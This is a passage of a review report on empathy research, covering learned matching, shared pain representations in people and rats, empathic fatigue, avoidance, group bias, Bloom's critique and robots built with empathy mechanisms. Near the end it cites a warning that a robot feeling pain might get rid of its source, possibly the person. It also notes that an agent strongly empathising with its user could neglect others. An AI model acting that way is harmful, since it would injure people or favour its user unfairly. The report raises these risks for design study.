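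A 1982 study found the opposite for babies' own cries. Heyes replies that those babies had made the recorded cries only 30 seconds earlier and had probably grown used to them. This may be true, but a theory that explains more crying by familiarity and less crying by boredom can fit either result. The preference for newborns' cries is better evidence, though evolution might have supplied a crude detector that happens to respond best to a newborn's voice. A more direct test would compare babies who had cried a great deal since birth with babies who had hardly cried.

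Supporters of an inborn mechanism have also relied on reports that newborns imitate faces. Heyes cites a study that tested more than 100 infants on 11 gestures at four ages between one and nine weeks and found no evidence that newborns imitate. She adds that children of depressed mothers see their feelings imitated less often and are less empathic. This is weaker evidence for learning, because these children also inherit their mothers' genes.

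### Retraining adults

In a 1982 experiment by Englis and colleagues, some adults had an unpleasant experience when they saw another person in distress, while others had a pleasant one. The researchers recorded bodily arousal, facial expressions and what the participants said they felt. Pairings that matched the other person's feeling strengthened empathy. Sixteen contrary pairings led to indifference or envy, which showed in the participants' arousal and faces. Adults have had decades to connect other people's expressions with their own feelings, so if an experimenter can reverse these connections in one session, they are unlikely to be fixed by genes.

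The Rescorla-Wagner rule allows such a fast change. With the invented learning rate of 0.2 from the earlier example, 16 contrary pairings would take the link from 0.89 to −0.95. But if 16 experiences could undo a lifetime of learning, a few evenings of competitive card games would leave people with little empathy for anyone. The participants may instead have learned something about one person in one situation, and kept their usual responses to other people and situations.

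A reversal may not need any pairings. In 1989 Lanzetta and Englis reported that people who merely expected to compete with someone responded to his pleasure and distress with the opposite emotion. Slow associative learning can't easily explain this result, which fits better with the appraisal in Heyes's Empathy2 or the friend-or-enemy sign in Byrnes's circuit.

People also adjust their empathy by watching how others react. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (2024), Zhou, Han and colleagues showed women videos of people receiving painful electrical stimulation and asked them to rate how bad they felt, from 0 to 100. The women then saw ratings that seemed to come from another viewer, but an algorithm had set them above each woman's own earlier ratings in the high-empathy group and below them in the low-empathy group. In the main study, with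 26 women in each group, the women's own ratings rose in the high-empathy group and fell in the low-empathy group. The change persisted when they watched new people in pain and no longer saw anyone else's ratings. Two further studies replicated the behavioural results.

Zhou and colleagues used the Rescorla-Wagner rule to model how the women learned to predict the other viewer's ratings. They then used the prediction errors to explain how the women's own ratings changed. On average, the model accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in ratings in the high-empathy group and 24 per cent in the low-empathy group.

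The equation is the same as in Heyes's Learned Matching, but the outcome here is another observer's reaction rather than the observer's own feeling. The women learned how people respond to pain, and responded more like that themselves. Byrnes would probably attribute this to a desire for approval. The women may also have changed only what they reported. Their scores on questionnaires about conformity and social desirability did not predict the change, which counts somewhat against this, but a general questionnaire may not detect the pressure to agree in a particular experiment. The researchers also found related changes in the anterior insula, a brain area that responds to pain.

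### Shared regions and shared codes

According to the perception-action model, seeing pain also activates the observer's own representation of pain in the brain. In 2004 Singer and colleagues scanned the brains of 16 women while either the woman being scanned or her partner, who sat beside the scanner, received a painful shock. The anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex became active in both cases. Areas that register the location and physical quality of a pain responded only when the woman herself received the shock. Many later studies have found a similar overlap.

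The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. A scanner measures changes in blood flow in small cubes of tissue, each containing a very large number of neurons. Suppose one cube contains 1,000 neurons that respond only to the observer's own pain and another 1,000 that respond only to other people's. The scanner would record about the same activity whether the observer or someone else was in pain, even though no neuron responded to both. These regions are also active in many tasks that don't involve pain, so some of their activity may be a response to anything important.

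Researchers can study the code more directly by comparing patterns of activity across many cubes. In 2011 Corrado Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that felt and seen pain produced similar local patterns in the insula and cingulate cortex. But in a 2016 study of 28 people, Anjali Krishnan and colleagues reported that the pattern that predicted how much heat hurt someone did not predict the same person's response to pictures of injuries, and the pattern for the pictures did not predict pain from heat. Pictures of injured hands are a poor substitute for a person in pain, so the experiments may not have compared the same thing. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain how much of the code felt and seen pain share in people.

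The evidence from rats is better because researchers can record from individual cells. *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Carrillo, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports neurons that responded both when a laser hurt the rat and when it saw another rat receive shocks. Most of these neurons did not respond to a sound that the rat had learned to fear, so they were not just signalling danger. The researchers trained a decoder, a program that estimates the strength of a stimulus from the neurons' activity. Although it was trained only on trials in which another rat was in pain, it could also estimate the intensity of the observer's own pain. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex made rats freeze less when another rat was shocked, but it did not reduce their freezing at the frightening sound.

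These cells are shared representations in the strict sense that the perception-action model requires. Learned Matching also predicts such cells, and the recordings do not show whether the rats inherited the connection or learned it.

### Dulling one's own pain

If people use their own capacity for pain to share another's, then dulling their own pain should also dull their empathy. In 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues gave people a placebo and told them it was an effective painkiller. They felt less pain from electric shocks than a control group and reported less empathy when another person received shocks. Their brains also responded less in the regions involved in both feeling pain and empathizing with another's. In a second experiment the researchers gave some participants naltrexone, which blocks the brain's own opioids, and it undid the placebo's effect on both pain and empathy.

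Ordinary painkillers may have a similar effect. In 2016 Dominik Mischkowski and colleagues gave students either paracetamol or a placebo, without telling them which. Those who took paracetamol responded less strongly to other people's pain. However, paracetamol also seems to weaken reactions to pleasant pictures, so it may dull emotions in general.

These experiments are stronger evidence than brain scans alone, because the researchers changed one kind of pain and observed an effect on the other. They fit the perception-action model, but simulation theory explains them equally well. A person who estimates another's pain by imagining the shock will give a lower estimate if shocks no longer hurt her much.

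Nicolas Danziger and colleagues found in 2006 that people born unable to feel pain judged pain from facial expressions about as well as others did, but tended to underestimate the pain of an injury when they could not see or hear the victim's reaction. So someone can sometimes recognize another person's pain without ever having felt pain, which matters for artificial agents that have nothing like it. But these people have other unpleasant feelings and may draw on those.

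### From a shared feeling to help

A shared feeling can be useful to the observer without benefiting anyone else. According to Gazzola and Keysers in *Feeling with others*, shared representations can motivate people to help and can also teach them what to fear. Much of the human evidence concerns learning fear. In *Physiological synchrony predicts observational threat learning in humans*, Pärnamets, Espinosa and Olsson (2020) studied 69 pairs of strangers. One person in each pair watched the other see a certain image and then receive shocks. The more closely the pair's sweating rose and fell together, the more strongly the observer later reacted to the image alone.

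That result is only a correlation, but Müllner-Huber, Anton-Boicuk and colleagues changed the shared feeling directly in *The causal role of affect sharing in driving vicarious fear learning* (2022). They hypnotised 39 students and suggested either that emotions could flow freely between them and another person or that thick glass kept the other person's emotions out. When the students watched someone receive shocks, they felt worse under the first suggestion, and afterwards they reacted more fearfully to the colour that had come before the shocks. They also looked at the person's face more, so attention may explain part of the effect. The experiment is good evidence that sharing a feeling helps people learn about danger, but it did not test whether they would help the person in pain.

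Sharing another's fear can even stop an animal or person from helping. In one early experiment, rats could have ended another rat's shock by pressing a bar, but they showed clear signs of fear and did not press it. They may have been too frightened to act, much as the student was too distressed to stay in the room.

Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues gave rats an easier way to prevent harm. A rat could press either of two levers for the same amount of food. Once it showed a preference, the preferred lever also began to shock a rat next door. In most versions of the experiment, the rat pressing the levers had received shocks itself beforehand. The table shows how many rats reduced their use of the preferred lever by more than chance would explain.

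| Version of the experiment | Rats that changed levers |
|---|---|
| The preferred lever gives the neighbour a shock | 9 of 24 |
| Neither lever gives a shock | 1 of 14 |
| The neighbour receives shocks at times unrelated to the levers | 0 of 8 |
| The rat has never received a shock itself | 2 of 14 |
| The neighbour is a stranger | 2 of 12 |
| The harmful lever gives two pellets and the other gives one | 3 of 7 |
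| The harmful lever gives three pellets and the other gives one | 0 of 11 |

Some rats changed their behaviour when it hurt another rat, but most did not, and a difference of two pellets was enough to stop the effect. As a group, rats that had never received a shock did not move away from the harmful lever. This suggests that the experience that produces contagion also leads rats to avoid harming others, although the researchers advise caution because the statistical evidence for the difference is modest. The rats that changed levers were those that reacted more when their neighbour was shocked, for example by taking longer to collect their food. How much the neighbour squeaked or froze did not predict which rats would change.

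The researchers then injected the anterior cingulate cortex of 11 rats with a drug that silences neurons, and that of 12 others with salt water. The rats given the drug kept pressing the harmful lever, while the others pressed it less. Carrillo and colleagues had found their shared pain cells in the same area, so this is the most direct evidence that a shared representation can influence what an animal does to another. It is not conclusive, because the drug silenced every cell in the area throughout the task. The researchers also tested only 13 of the rats on whether they could still switch levers for food, which is too few to rule out a small effect on flexibility.

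The 2025 review *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes Hess and colleagues' later version of the task as a replication. In this version, rats chose between a lever that gave them food but shocked the neighbour and a lever that did neither. Females tended to deliver more shocks than males, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes. Experience of pain also seems to matter in monkeys. SHiPS Education's *The Evolution of Morality* describes an experiment in which some monkeys went hungry rather than shock another monkey, and those that had been shocked themselves were more likely to go hungry.

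Any of these animals could have acted as it did without caring about the other. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues acknowledge that a rat may change levers only to end its own discomfort, and note that rats also change levers to avoid loud noise or bright light. A better test would give the rat an easy way to stop seeing and hearing its neighbour. If the rat used it and kept pressing the harmful lever, it wanted only its own relief. Rats also learn to free trapped companions, which the neuroscientist Jean Decety calls "the first evidence of helping behavior triggered by empathy in rats" in UChicago News' *Helping your fellow rat*, but they may do this only because they want company.

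In people, researchers can measure both the shared feeling and the help given. Gazzola and Keysers report that activity in the cingulate cortex correlates with how much money someone gives to reduce another's pain. But people can have the mechanism for sharing feelings without using it. Gazzola and Keysers also report that people with psychopathy show weaker shared responses when they simply watch others, but not when told to empathise.

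In 2022 Helena Hartmann and colleagues tested whether a fake painkiller would make people help others less. People who believed they had taken a painkiller put less physical effort into reducing another person's pain than a control group did. Across all participants, those who found the other's pain more unpleasant helped more often. But the groups did not differ reliably in how much empathy they reported, so the evidence linking dulled pain to reduced help is stronger than the evidence linking either to empathy.

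Zhou and colleagues asked participants how much time they would spend helping the person in pain. In the high-empathy group, the average offer rose from 20.8 to 26.1 minutes. In the low-empathy group, it rose from 24.7 to 26.5 minutes, a change that could easily be due to chance. Women who had learned to report less empathy were therefore, on average, no less willing to help. Within each group, however, those whose empathy ratings rose more, or fell less, tended to increase their offers more. Empathy and willingness to help seem to be connected, but something other than empathy kept the offers up when the ratings fell. It may have been sympathy, or a belief that one ought to help. Making an offer also required no sacrifice from the women.

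## Experiments and surveys on empathic failure: fatigue, avoidance, numbers and group bias

If experience shapes empathy, its effects should be easiest to see in people who see others in pain every day at work. Zhou and colleagues lowered women's empathy ratings by showing them one stranger's low ratings. Nurses, by comparison, spend years among colleagues who stay calm around pain, and they have to stay calm themselves.

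### Fatigue

In *Physicians Down-Regulate Their Pain Empathy Response* (2010), Decety and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity in physicians and people with no medical training while they watched short clips of hands and feet being either pricked by a needle or touched with a cotton bud. The people without medical training responded differently to the two kinds of clip after about 110 milliseconds, and again a few hundred milliseconds later. Physicians showed neither difference.

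*How Situational Context Impacts Empathic Responses and Brain Activation Patterns* interprets the missing early response as a sign that physicians regulate their feelings almost at once. Heyes thinks learning explains it more easily. The recordings fit both views, because a response suppressed within a tenth of a second looks the same as one the physician no longer has. The study also compared two groups rather than the same people before and after training, so medicine may attract people who already react less to needles.

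In 2007, Yawei Cheng and colleagues published an earlier brain-scanning study whose results look more like suppression. *Empathy in Clinical Practice* reports that in people without medical training, similar clips activated brain regions involved in pain, while in physicians they activated regions involved in attention and self-control instead. But these physicians practised acupuncture, so they saw a needle in the skin as a treatment that hardly hurts. Someone who simulated the other person's experience with this knowledge would also feel little, without having to suppress anything.

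Cheng's group later asked nurses to look at photographs of injuries and imagine that each had happened to a friend or relative, either in hospital or at home. According to *Differences in empathy toward patients between medical and nonmedical students*, the nurses' anterior insula and cingulate cortex responded less to the hospital injuries than to those at home. Nurses with longer careers reported weaker feelings about the hospital injuries only. This is hard to explain if nurses simply used up their empathy. Learned Matching can accommodate it, because what people learn often depends on where they learned it. In the Rescorla-Wagner formula, the hospital could become a cue with a strength of −1, which would cancel an injury's strength of 1 without changing the response to injuries elsewhere.

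Part of the decline in empathy usually attributed to medical training may also reflect an unusually high starting point. In *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network*, senior medical students saw less pain in people's faces than junior ones did, mostly because the newest students gave higher ratings than everyone else. Senior students rated the faces much as people with no medical education did, although activity in their insula and cingulate cortex tracked the ratings less closely.

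None of these experiments measured exhaustion, which is different from responding less to pain. *Empathy in Clinical Practice* did, in a survey of 7,584 physicians. Burnout and secondary trauma were more common among physicians who reported a lot of personal distress or had trouble identifying their own emotions. Those with more "empathic concern", which this report calls sympathy, tended to get more satisfaction from helping patients. Years of experience made no difference to empathy scores after the researchers allowed for age and gender. Each physician answered only once, so exhaustion may have caused the distress.

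A 2014 training experiment by Olga Klimecki, Singer and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. After practising sharing the suffering they saw in videos, women felt worse when they watched. The same women then practised compassion, a warm concern for the person suffering, and their negative feelings fell back while their positive ones increased. This suggests that compassion need not exhaust people the way shared distress does, at least over a few days.

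Workload also affects burnout. In 2017 Maria Panagioti and colleagues pooled 19 controlled studies of ways to reduce burnout in physicians. Changes to the organisation, such as different shifts or less work, reduced burnout by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for programmes that taught individual doctors to cope. The benefit of a lighter schedule can be explained without a theory of empathy.

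### Avoidance

People can also decide not to empathise before they have felt anything. Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019). In the basic version, participants chose 40 times between two decks of cards, both of which led to photographs of child refugees. After choosing the "Feel" deck, they tried to feel what the child was feeling and wrote a sentence about it. After choosing "Describe", they wrote a sentence about the child's age and gender. A timer made both tasks last at least ten seconds, and nobody asked participants for money or help.

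Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, participants chose empathy 35.5 per cent of the time. Some of this avoidance may reflect the effort of writing, since stating a child's age is easier than describing her feelings. In the strictest comparison, participants described an angry person's emotion in three words whichever deck they chose, but were told to share the emotion only if they chose the empathy deck. They chose that deck 41 per cent of the time, so they still preferred to avoid empathy, though less strongly.

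Participants avoided sharing happiness about as often as anger or sadness, so the unpleasantness of other people's suffering is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In one study they chose empathy 34 per cent of the time for happy faces and 35 per cent for angry ones. In hypothetical choices about pay, they wanted about 39 cents more, on average, to empathise with someone than to describe them. The odds of choosing empathy also fell by about 2 per cent with each trial, which would more than halve them over 40 trials.

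Cameron and colleagues conclude that people avoid empathy because it takes mental effort and they doubt that they can do it well. To test this, they gave people false feedback during practice. Participants who were told that they were better than 95 per cent of others at describing, but only 50 per cent at empathising, later chose empathy 22 per cent of the time in one study and 33 per cent in another. Reversing the feedback raised the figures to 48 and 51 per cent, so even people who believed that they were exceptionally good at empathy chose it only about half the time. The lower figures partly reflect praise for describing, which the feedback presented as the task those participants were better at.

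Two studies from 2026 raise further doubts about the role of effort. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, 24 healthy participants rated empathy as more effortful than describing, but those who found it hardest did not avoid it noticeably more. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* found no reliable link between people's choices and their ratings of effort, unpleasantness or success. Cameron and colleagues had found a correlation of −0.23 between effort and choosing empathy. In the second study, plausible values for the task of sharing feelings ranged from −0.15 to 0.45. Neither study was large, but there is now better evidence that people avoid empathy than that effort is the reason.

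In *Empathy: A Motivated Account* (2014), Zaki argues more generally that people approach or avoid empathy according to what they expect to gain or lose by it. Empathy can bring pleasant feelings, closer relationships and a good reputation, but also distress, requests for money and a disadvantage in competition. People act on these motives by choosing which situations to enter, what to attend to and how to interpret what they see. For example, Laura Shaw, Batson and Matthew Todd found in 1994 that people who expected a demanding request for help from a homeless man preferred to hear a less moving version of his appeal. In a field experiment by James Andreoni and colleagues, Salvation Army collectors at a supermarket received much more money when they asked aloud, but many shoppers used another door to avoid them.

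Zaki's account explains these cases well, although it can explain almost any choice unless someone measures the gains and losses beforehand. It also explains little about what produces the feeling once a person allows it. Byrnes's circuit gives people a motive to look away from suffering, but it should also make a stranger's happiness mildly attractive. In his rough formula, a stranger with an importance of 0.05 and a seeming pleasure of 8 brings a reward of only 0.4, which even a little effort could outweigh. Learned Matching and the perception-action model describe a response that takes almost no effort, so under these models the results would have to come from the instruction to empathise deliberately. Simulation explains the results most easily, because imagining one stranger after another takes effort whether or not the strangers are happy.

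### Numbers

In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars to answer a survey, then asked them to donate to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported in 2005 that people gave more to save one identified child than to save a group of eight. In 2014, Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues reported that compassion can start to fade when the number of children rises from one to two.

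These experiments have not replicated well. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 across studies of identified victims. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison between Rokia and the statistics with about 1,000 people and found no difference. A large replication of one of Kogut and Ritov's studies also failed. However, a 2019 meta-analysis by Marcus Butts and colleagues found that people help less, on average, as the number in need grows. The decline is probably real in some circumstances, but smaller and less dependable than the early studies suggested.

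The equal donations in the failed replication still mean that concern hardly grew with the number of people in need. If concern for *n* people were *n* times the concern for one, the statistics about millions would have brought in far more money than Rokia did. William Desvousges and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1993, when they asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

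From all the theories in this report, we would expect a response that doesn't grow with the number of people suffering. A simulator imagines one person's situation at a time. The perception-action model and Learned Matching start from signs of an individual's feeling, such as a face or voice, which a statistic lacks. Byrnes's formula has no term for how many people are suffering. An artificial agent with any of these mechanisms would need some other way to take numbers into account.

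A decline in feeling from one victim to eight needs a further explanation. One possibility is divided attention. Another is that people suppress their feelings when they expect caring to be expensive. Cameron and Payne tested this in 2011 and found that people felt less for eight children than for one only if they expected a request for money, as Zaki's account predicts. *To empathize with a group or an individual?* (Moche, Noryd and colleagues, 2025) adapts the card task to compare groups with individuals, so researchers can study the choice to empathise separately from the choice to donate.

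### Group bias in people

When someone watches a needle enter another person's hand, the same muscle in her own hand becomes slightly harder to activate. Researchers can measure this by applying a magnetic pulse to her motor cortex and recording how much the muscle twitches. *Racial Bias Reduces Empathic Sensorimotor Resonance with Other-Race Pain* (Avenanti, Sirigu and Aglioti, 2010) used this method with black and white participants. The effect appeared when the hand belonged to someone from the participant's own racial group, but not the other group. The gap was larger in people with stronger implicit racial bias, which psychologists measure by how quickly people make associations.

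The researchers also showed participants a hand coloured violet. If unfamiliarity caused the bias, the violet hand should have produced the weakest response, but participants responded to its pain. This suggests that people begin with some response to any human hand and lose it for groups they have learned to regard as outsiders. Azevedo, Macaluso and colleagues (2012), in *Their pain is not our pain*, tested violet hands again, using a brain scanner and measuring pupil size. This time the insula and the pupils responded more to pain in own-race hands than in other-race or violet hands, as the perception-action model would predict. The two experiments measured different parts of the response, so both results may be right, and it remains unclear whether unfamiliarity or learned prejudice matters more.

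In a 2012 experiment, Feng Sheng and Shihui Han recorded the brain activity of Chinese adults looking at Asian and white faces, some with expressions of pain. As Heyes reports, the response to outgroup pain was already weaker about 200 milliseconds after the face appeared. She considers this too early for Empathy2 to have appraised the feeling, and suggests that people pay less attention to faces they have identified as foreign. Sheng and Han's other results support her suggestion, since the bias shrank when participants had to judge how much pain each person felt, and when the experimenters put some of the white people on the participant's own team for a competition.

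Moral judgement, such as blame, can have a similar effect within a single group. *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue* cites an experiment in which participants were more sensitive to the pain of people who had caught AIDS from a blood transfusion than to the same pain in people who had caught it through drug use.

It is less certain where in the brain group bias occurs. *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition*, a 2021 meta-analysis, found stronger activity for ingroup members in the medial prefrontal cortex, which people use when they think about others' minds. *A Meta‐Analysis of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies on In‐Group and Out‐Group* categorisation, from 2026, instead points to areas that include the postcentral gyrus, the posterior cingulate and the amygdala. Several of the best-known experiments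 found the bias in yet another area, the anterior insula. Small samples and different tasks may explain the disagreement, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any single imaging study.

In *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences in costly helping* (2010), Hein, Silani and colleagues had football fans watch a supporter of their own team or of a rival team receive painful shocks. The fans could then spare him some of the pain by taking it themselves. Activity in the anterior insula when they saw a fellow supporter in pain predicted who would help him. For the rival, the best predictors of refusing to help were a low opinion of him and activity in the nucleus accumbens, an area that responds to rewards.

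Byrnes's friend-or-enemy sign would produce this second result. Learned Matching also allows it, since a fan has often been happy when rival supporters were miserable. Simulation and the perception-action model explain why someone might feel less for a rival, but not why he would enjoy the rival's pain. The evidence for enjoyment is indirect, however, because the nucleus accumbens is also active in other situations and its activity alone does not show that anyone felt pleasure.

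### Rats that free only familiar kinds

Rats show a group bias that race and politics can't explain. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues put a rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a clear tube, whose door only the free rat could open. The free rats were all Sprague-Dawleys, a white strain, and some of the trapped ones were Long-Evans rats, which are white with a black hood. Each pair spent an hour a day together for 12 days or slightly more, and the researchers counted how many free rats learned to open the door.

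| Free rat's history | Trapped rat | Rats that learned to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with its own strain | Cagemate of its own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with its own strain | Stranger of its own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with a Long-Evans rat | That same Long-Evans rat | 5 of 7 |
| Never lived with a Long-Evans rat | Long-Evans stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Once lived with a Long-Evans rat for two weeks | Long-Evans stranger | 8 of 12 |
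| Raised by Long-Evans rats from birth | Long-Evans stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Raised by Long-Evans rats from birth | Stranger of its own strain | 1 of 8 |

After two weeks with one Long-Evans rat, most rats were willing to free others of that strain. Rats that had grown up among Long-Evans rats ignored trapped members of their own strain. Similarity therefore seems to have no effect without social contact, which contradicts the perception-action model's claim that similarity itself strengthens empathy. The results are more consistent with the model's emphasis on familiarity.

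The fostered rats are also a problem for Learned Matching. If a rat learns from its own squeaks and smell, it should respond to its own strain even if it has never met another member. Heyes could reply that opening a door does not measure shared feeling, and that the rats caught the stranger's distress but did not want to act on it. The number of alarm calls did not differ between familiar and unfamiliar strains, and neither did the anxiety that the free rats had shown in an open arena. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that the trapped rats' distress or the free rats' general anxiety explains the results, but neither measure shows what the free rats felt about the trapped ones.

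The groups were small, and a rat that opens the door may only want company. The fostered rats were also more anxious and slower to start opening the door. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a 2024 review, lends the pattern some support, as it found that 4 of 7 studies reported differences by strain or familiarity. It also describes a finding that adolescent rats share equally with both groups and show the bias only in adulthood.

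### Unlearning a bias

People may be able to lose a group bias as quickly as the rats did. Hein, Engelmann and colleagues tested this in *How learning shapes the empathic brain* (2016) with 40 Swiss men, 38 of whom had usable scans. The outgroup was men of Balkan descent, a minority that people in Switzerland often portray as a problem. At the start, participants' left anterior insula responded more to a Swiss man's pain than to a Balkan man's.

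Each participant then faced 20 painful shocks. Before each one, another man could give up five francs to cancel it, and did so 15 times. This helper had a typical Balkan name for half of the participants and a typical Swiss name for the others. Afterwards, the participants watched a new Swiss man and a new Balkan man receive shocks. The insula responded more strongly than before to the new Balkan man's pain in participants whom a Balkan man had helped, but its response did not change reliably in those whom a Swiss man had helped.

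The researchers attribute the difference to surprise. They used a version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule in which the learning signal is 0.3 × (*λ* − *V*). *λ* was 54 when the helper paid and 6 when he didn't, and *V* started at the participant's first impression of him on the same scale. If a participant first rates the Balkan man at 25 and the Swiss man at 40, the first act of help produces a signal of 0.3 × (54 − 25) = 8.7 when it comes from the Balkan man, but only 0.3 × (54 − 40) = 4.2 when it comes from the Swiss man. Participants whose brains showed a stronger learning signal changed more, and the signals from the first two acts of help best predicted the change.

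Learned Matching does not predict this result, because it requires the participant to feel distress while the other man shows distress. Here the participant felt relief because the other man had been generous. Byrnes's suggestion that people become friends by association with good things fits much better, as does the researchers' view that empathy follows from valuing someone. The change also extended to a man who had done nothing for the participant, just as the rats' helpfulness extended to strangers.

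The experiment tested only young men, with about 20 in each group, and measured the change minutes after the help. The statistical evidence that two kind acts are enough is modest, and the researchers advise treating the exact number with caution. They also did not test whether participants would go on to help a Balkan man. A 2013 study by Xiangyu Zuo and Han suggests that longer experience with another group can also reduce bias. Chinese people who had lived for years in Western countries responded about equally to pain in Asian and white people. But people with less bias may be more willing to live abroad, which could explain the result.

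Changing people's beliefs about empathy seems less reliable than changing their experience. *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality* (2022) reports that people who came to see empathy as unlimited felt more of it for outsiders. In one study, 200 Americans learned to see empathy as either limited or unlimited and then read the testimonies of Syrian refugees who had survived torture. But *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (2025) tested several short interventions, including one of this kind, and found that they could make people less inclined to empathise but not more, perhaps because it is easier to give people a reason not to.

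### Bloom's case against empathy

In *Against Empathy* (2016), Paul Bloom argues that these failures make empathy a poor moral guide. He compares it to a spotlight, which lights up whoever it falls on and leaves everyone else in the dark. People empathise more readily with those who are attractive or like themselves, and with one child than with a statistic. Feeling a victim's pain can also lead to cruelty by making someone eager to punish. Bloom instead recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about people's welfare without sharing their feelings, and thinking carefully about what would help.

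One of his best pieces of evidence comes from Batson, who generally defends the moral value of such feelings. In 1995 Batson and colleagues told people about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment. They could move her ahead of other children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of those who tried to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings. The feeling gave people a real motive to help Sheri, but at the expense of children who had not been described to them.

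*Empathy at the Gates* replies that the biases may come from people's incentives rather than from empathy itself. If people avoid empathy when it seems burdensome, but accept the burden for their families, then better incentives could lead them to empathise with others too. The results on feedback and on help from outsiders support this, although the paper acknowledges that many of the studies define empathy broadly. Heyes similarly denies that the matching mechanism evolved to favour relatives and allies. People can relearn what they have learned, but they can also learn to feel less in callous surroundings.

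Another reply is that compassion shares some of empathy's faults. Bohn's *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* describes experiments in which Julian Scheffer, Cameron and Michael Inzlicht adapted the card task to compassion. Participants often avoided compassion too, found it mentally demanding, and avoided it less for people close to them. A programme of compassion without empathy would therefore still have to overcome avoidance and favouritism.

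These replies show that empathy's biases can change and that its main competitor has them too. They do not show that empathy corrects itself, because in every successful case something else directed it, such as an experimenter's feedback, a new team or a helpful stranger. Bloom can accept all of this and conclude that the moral task is to decide where to direct empathy. His critics can answer that people who have decided whom to help may still need a feeling to make them do it. Bloom's point is more pressing for designers of artificial agents, because an agent that empathised strongly with its user could treat everyone else as Batson's participants treated the other children on the list.

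### The failures against the theories

In the table, "predicted" means the result follows from how the mechanism works. "Compatible" means the theory needs an extra assumption, such as a change in attention. "Unexplained" means the theory gives no reason to expect the result, or gives a reason to expect the opposite. Zaki's account is mostly about when people use empathy, so it can be true alongside any of the others.

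| Failure or change | Simulation | Perception-action model | Learned Matching | Byrnes's circuit | Zaki's motivated account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' weaker early response to pain | Compatible | Compatible | Predicted | Compatible | Compatible |
| Nurses' weaker response in hospital than at home | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Avoiding strangers who suffer | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Predicted | Predicted |
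| Avoiding strangers who are happy | Compatible | Unexplained | Unexplained | Compatible | Compatible |
| Concern that hardly grows with the number of victims | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Compatible |
| Less concern for several victims than for one (disputed) | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Predicted |
| Weaker response to pain in another racial group | Compatible | Predicted | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
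| Reward activity at a rival's pain | Unexplained | Unexplained | Predicted | Predicted | Compatible |
| Fostered rats that ignore their own strain | Unexplained | Unexplained | Unexplained | Compatible | Compatible |
| Stronger response to outsiders after help from one of them | Unexplained | Compatible | Unexplained | Predicted | Compatible |

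## Simulated agents and robots given an empathy mechanism

Researchers can test what an empathy mechanism does by comparing a simulated agent that has it with an otherwise identical copy that lacks it, which psychologists can't do with people. But the researchers also choose the agent's rewards and environment, so the agent may help only because they programmed it to. For each of these systems, we therefore need to separate what the researchers built in from what the system learned.

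### Robots that learn from a caregiver's face

Some early empathic robots learned to match people's feelings. *Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting* (Watanabe, Ogino and Asada, 2007) describes a robot whose caregiver imitated or exaggerated its expressions, as parents do with babies. The robot linked each face it saw with its own internal state at the time. Afterwards, a person's expression could put the robot into the corresponding state, which it then showed on its face. Heyes's Learned Matching describes the same process in infants.

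The designers supplied the robot's internal states. In an earlier version, described in *Categorization of internal state and facial expression by observing others* (Watanabe, Ogino and Asada, 2006), they based these states on the psychologist James Russell's map of emotions. The robot learned only which human facial expression went with which state. It could respond to a sad person by looking sad, which requires no motive to help.

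Asada later proposed a longer course of development for robots. It starts with emotional contagion, and sympathy appears only after the robot has learned to distinguish itself from others. Envy and pleasure at others' misfortune come at the end of the same process, so a robot that completed it would develop these as well as sympathy.

*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) describes other robots that learned from caregivers. Cynthia Breazeal's group spoke to a robot called Leonardo the way people speak to infants, and it learned to treat Cookie Monster as bad and Big Bird as good. In 2015 Lim and Okuno built a robot with physical states of its own. In such a robot, a low battery could be the equivalent of hunger. The robot learned about its states from a caregiver's praise, prohibition and comfort.

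A robot with its own needs has something at stake, but this does not make it helpful. Lim and Yalçin warn that a robot that feels pain and wants to reduce it might get rid of the source, which could be the person who wants its empathy. The student who left the room had the same motive, but a robot might act on it more drastically.

### Shared neurons in a small network

The network in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* played Frog in a simple game in which Frog and Toad cross a strip of ground together. Hopping over rough ground uses up energy, and an animal with none left is stuck until it catches a fly or its companion helps. The strip scrolls only if both animals keep moving, so a stranded Toad holds up Frog too. Frog can hop, jump for a fly, leap five spaces, or help Toad. Helping uses one unit of Frog's energy and gives Toad two.

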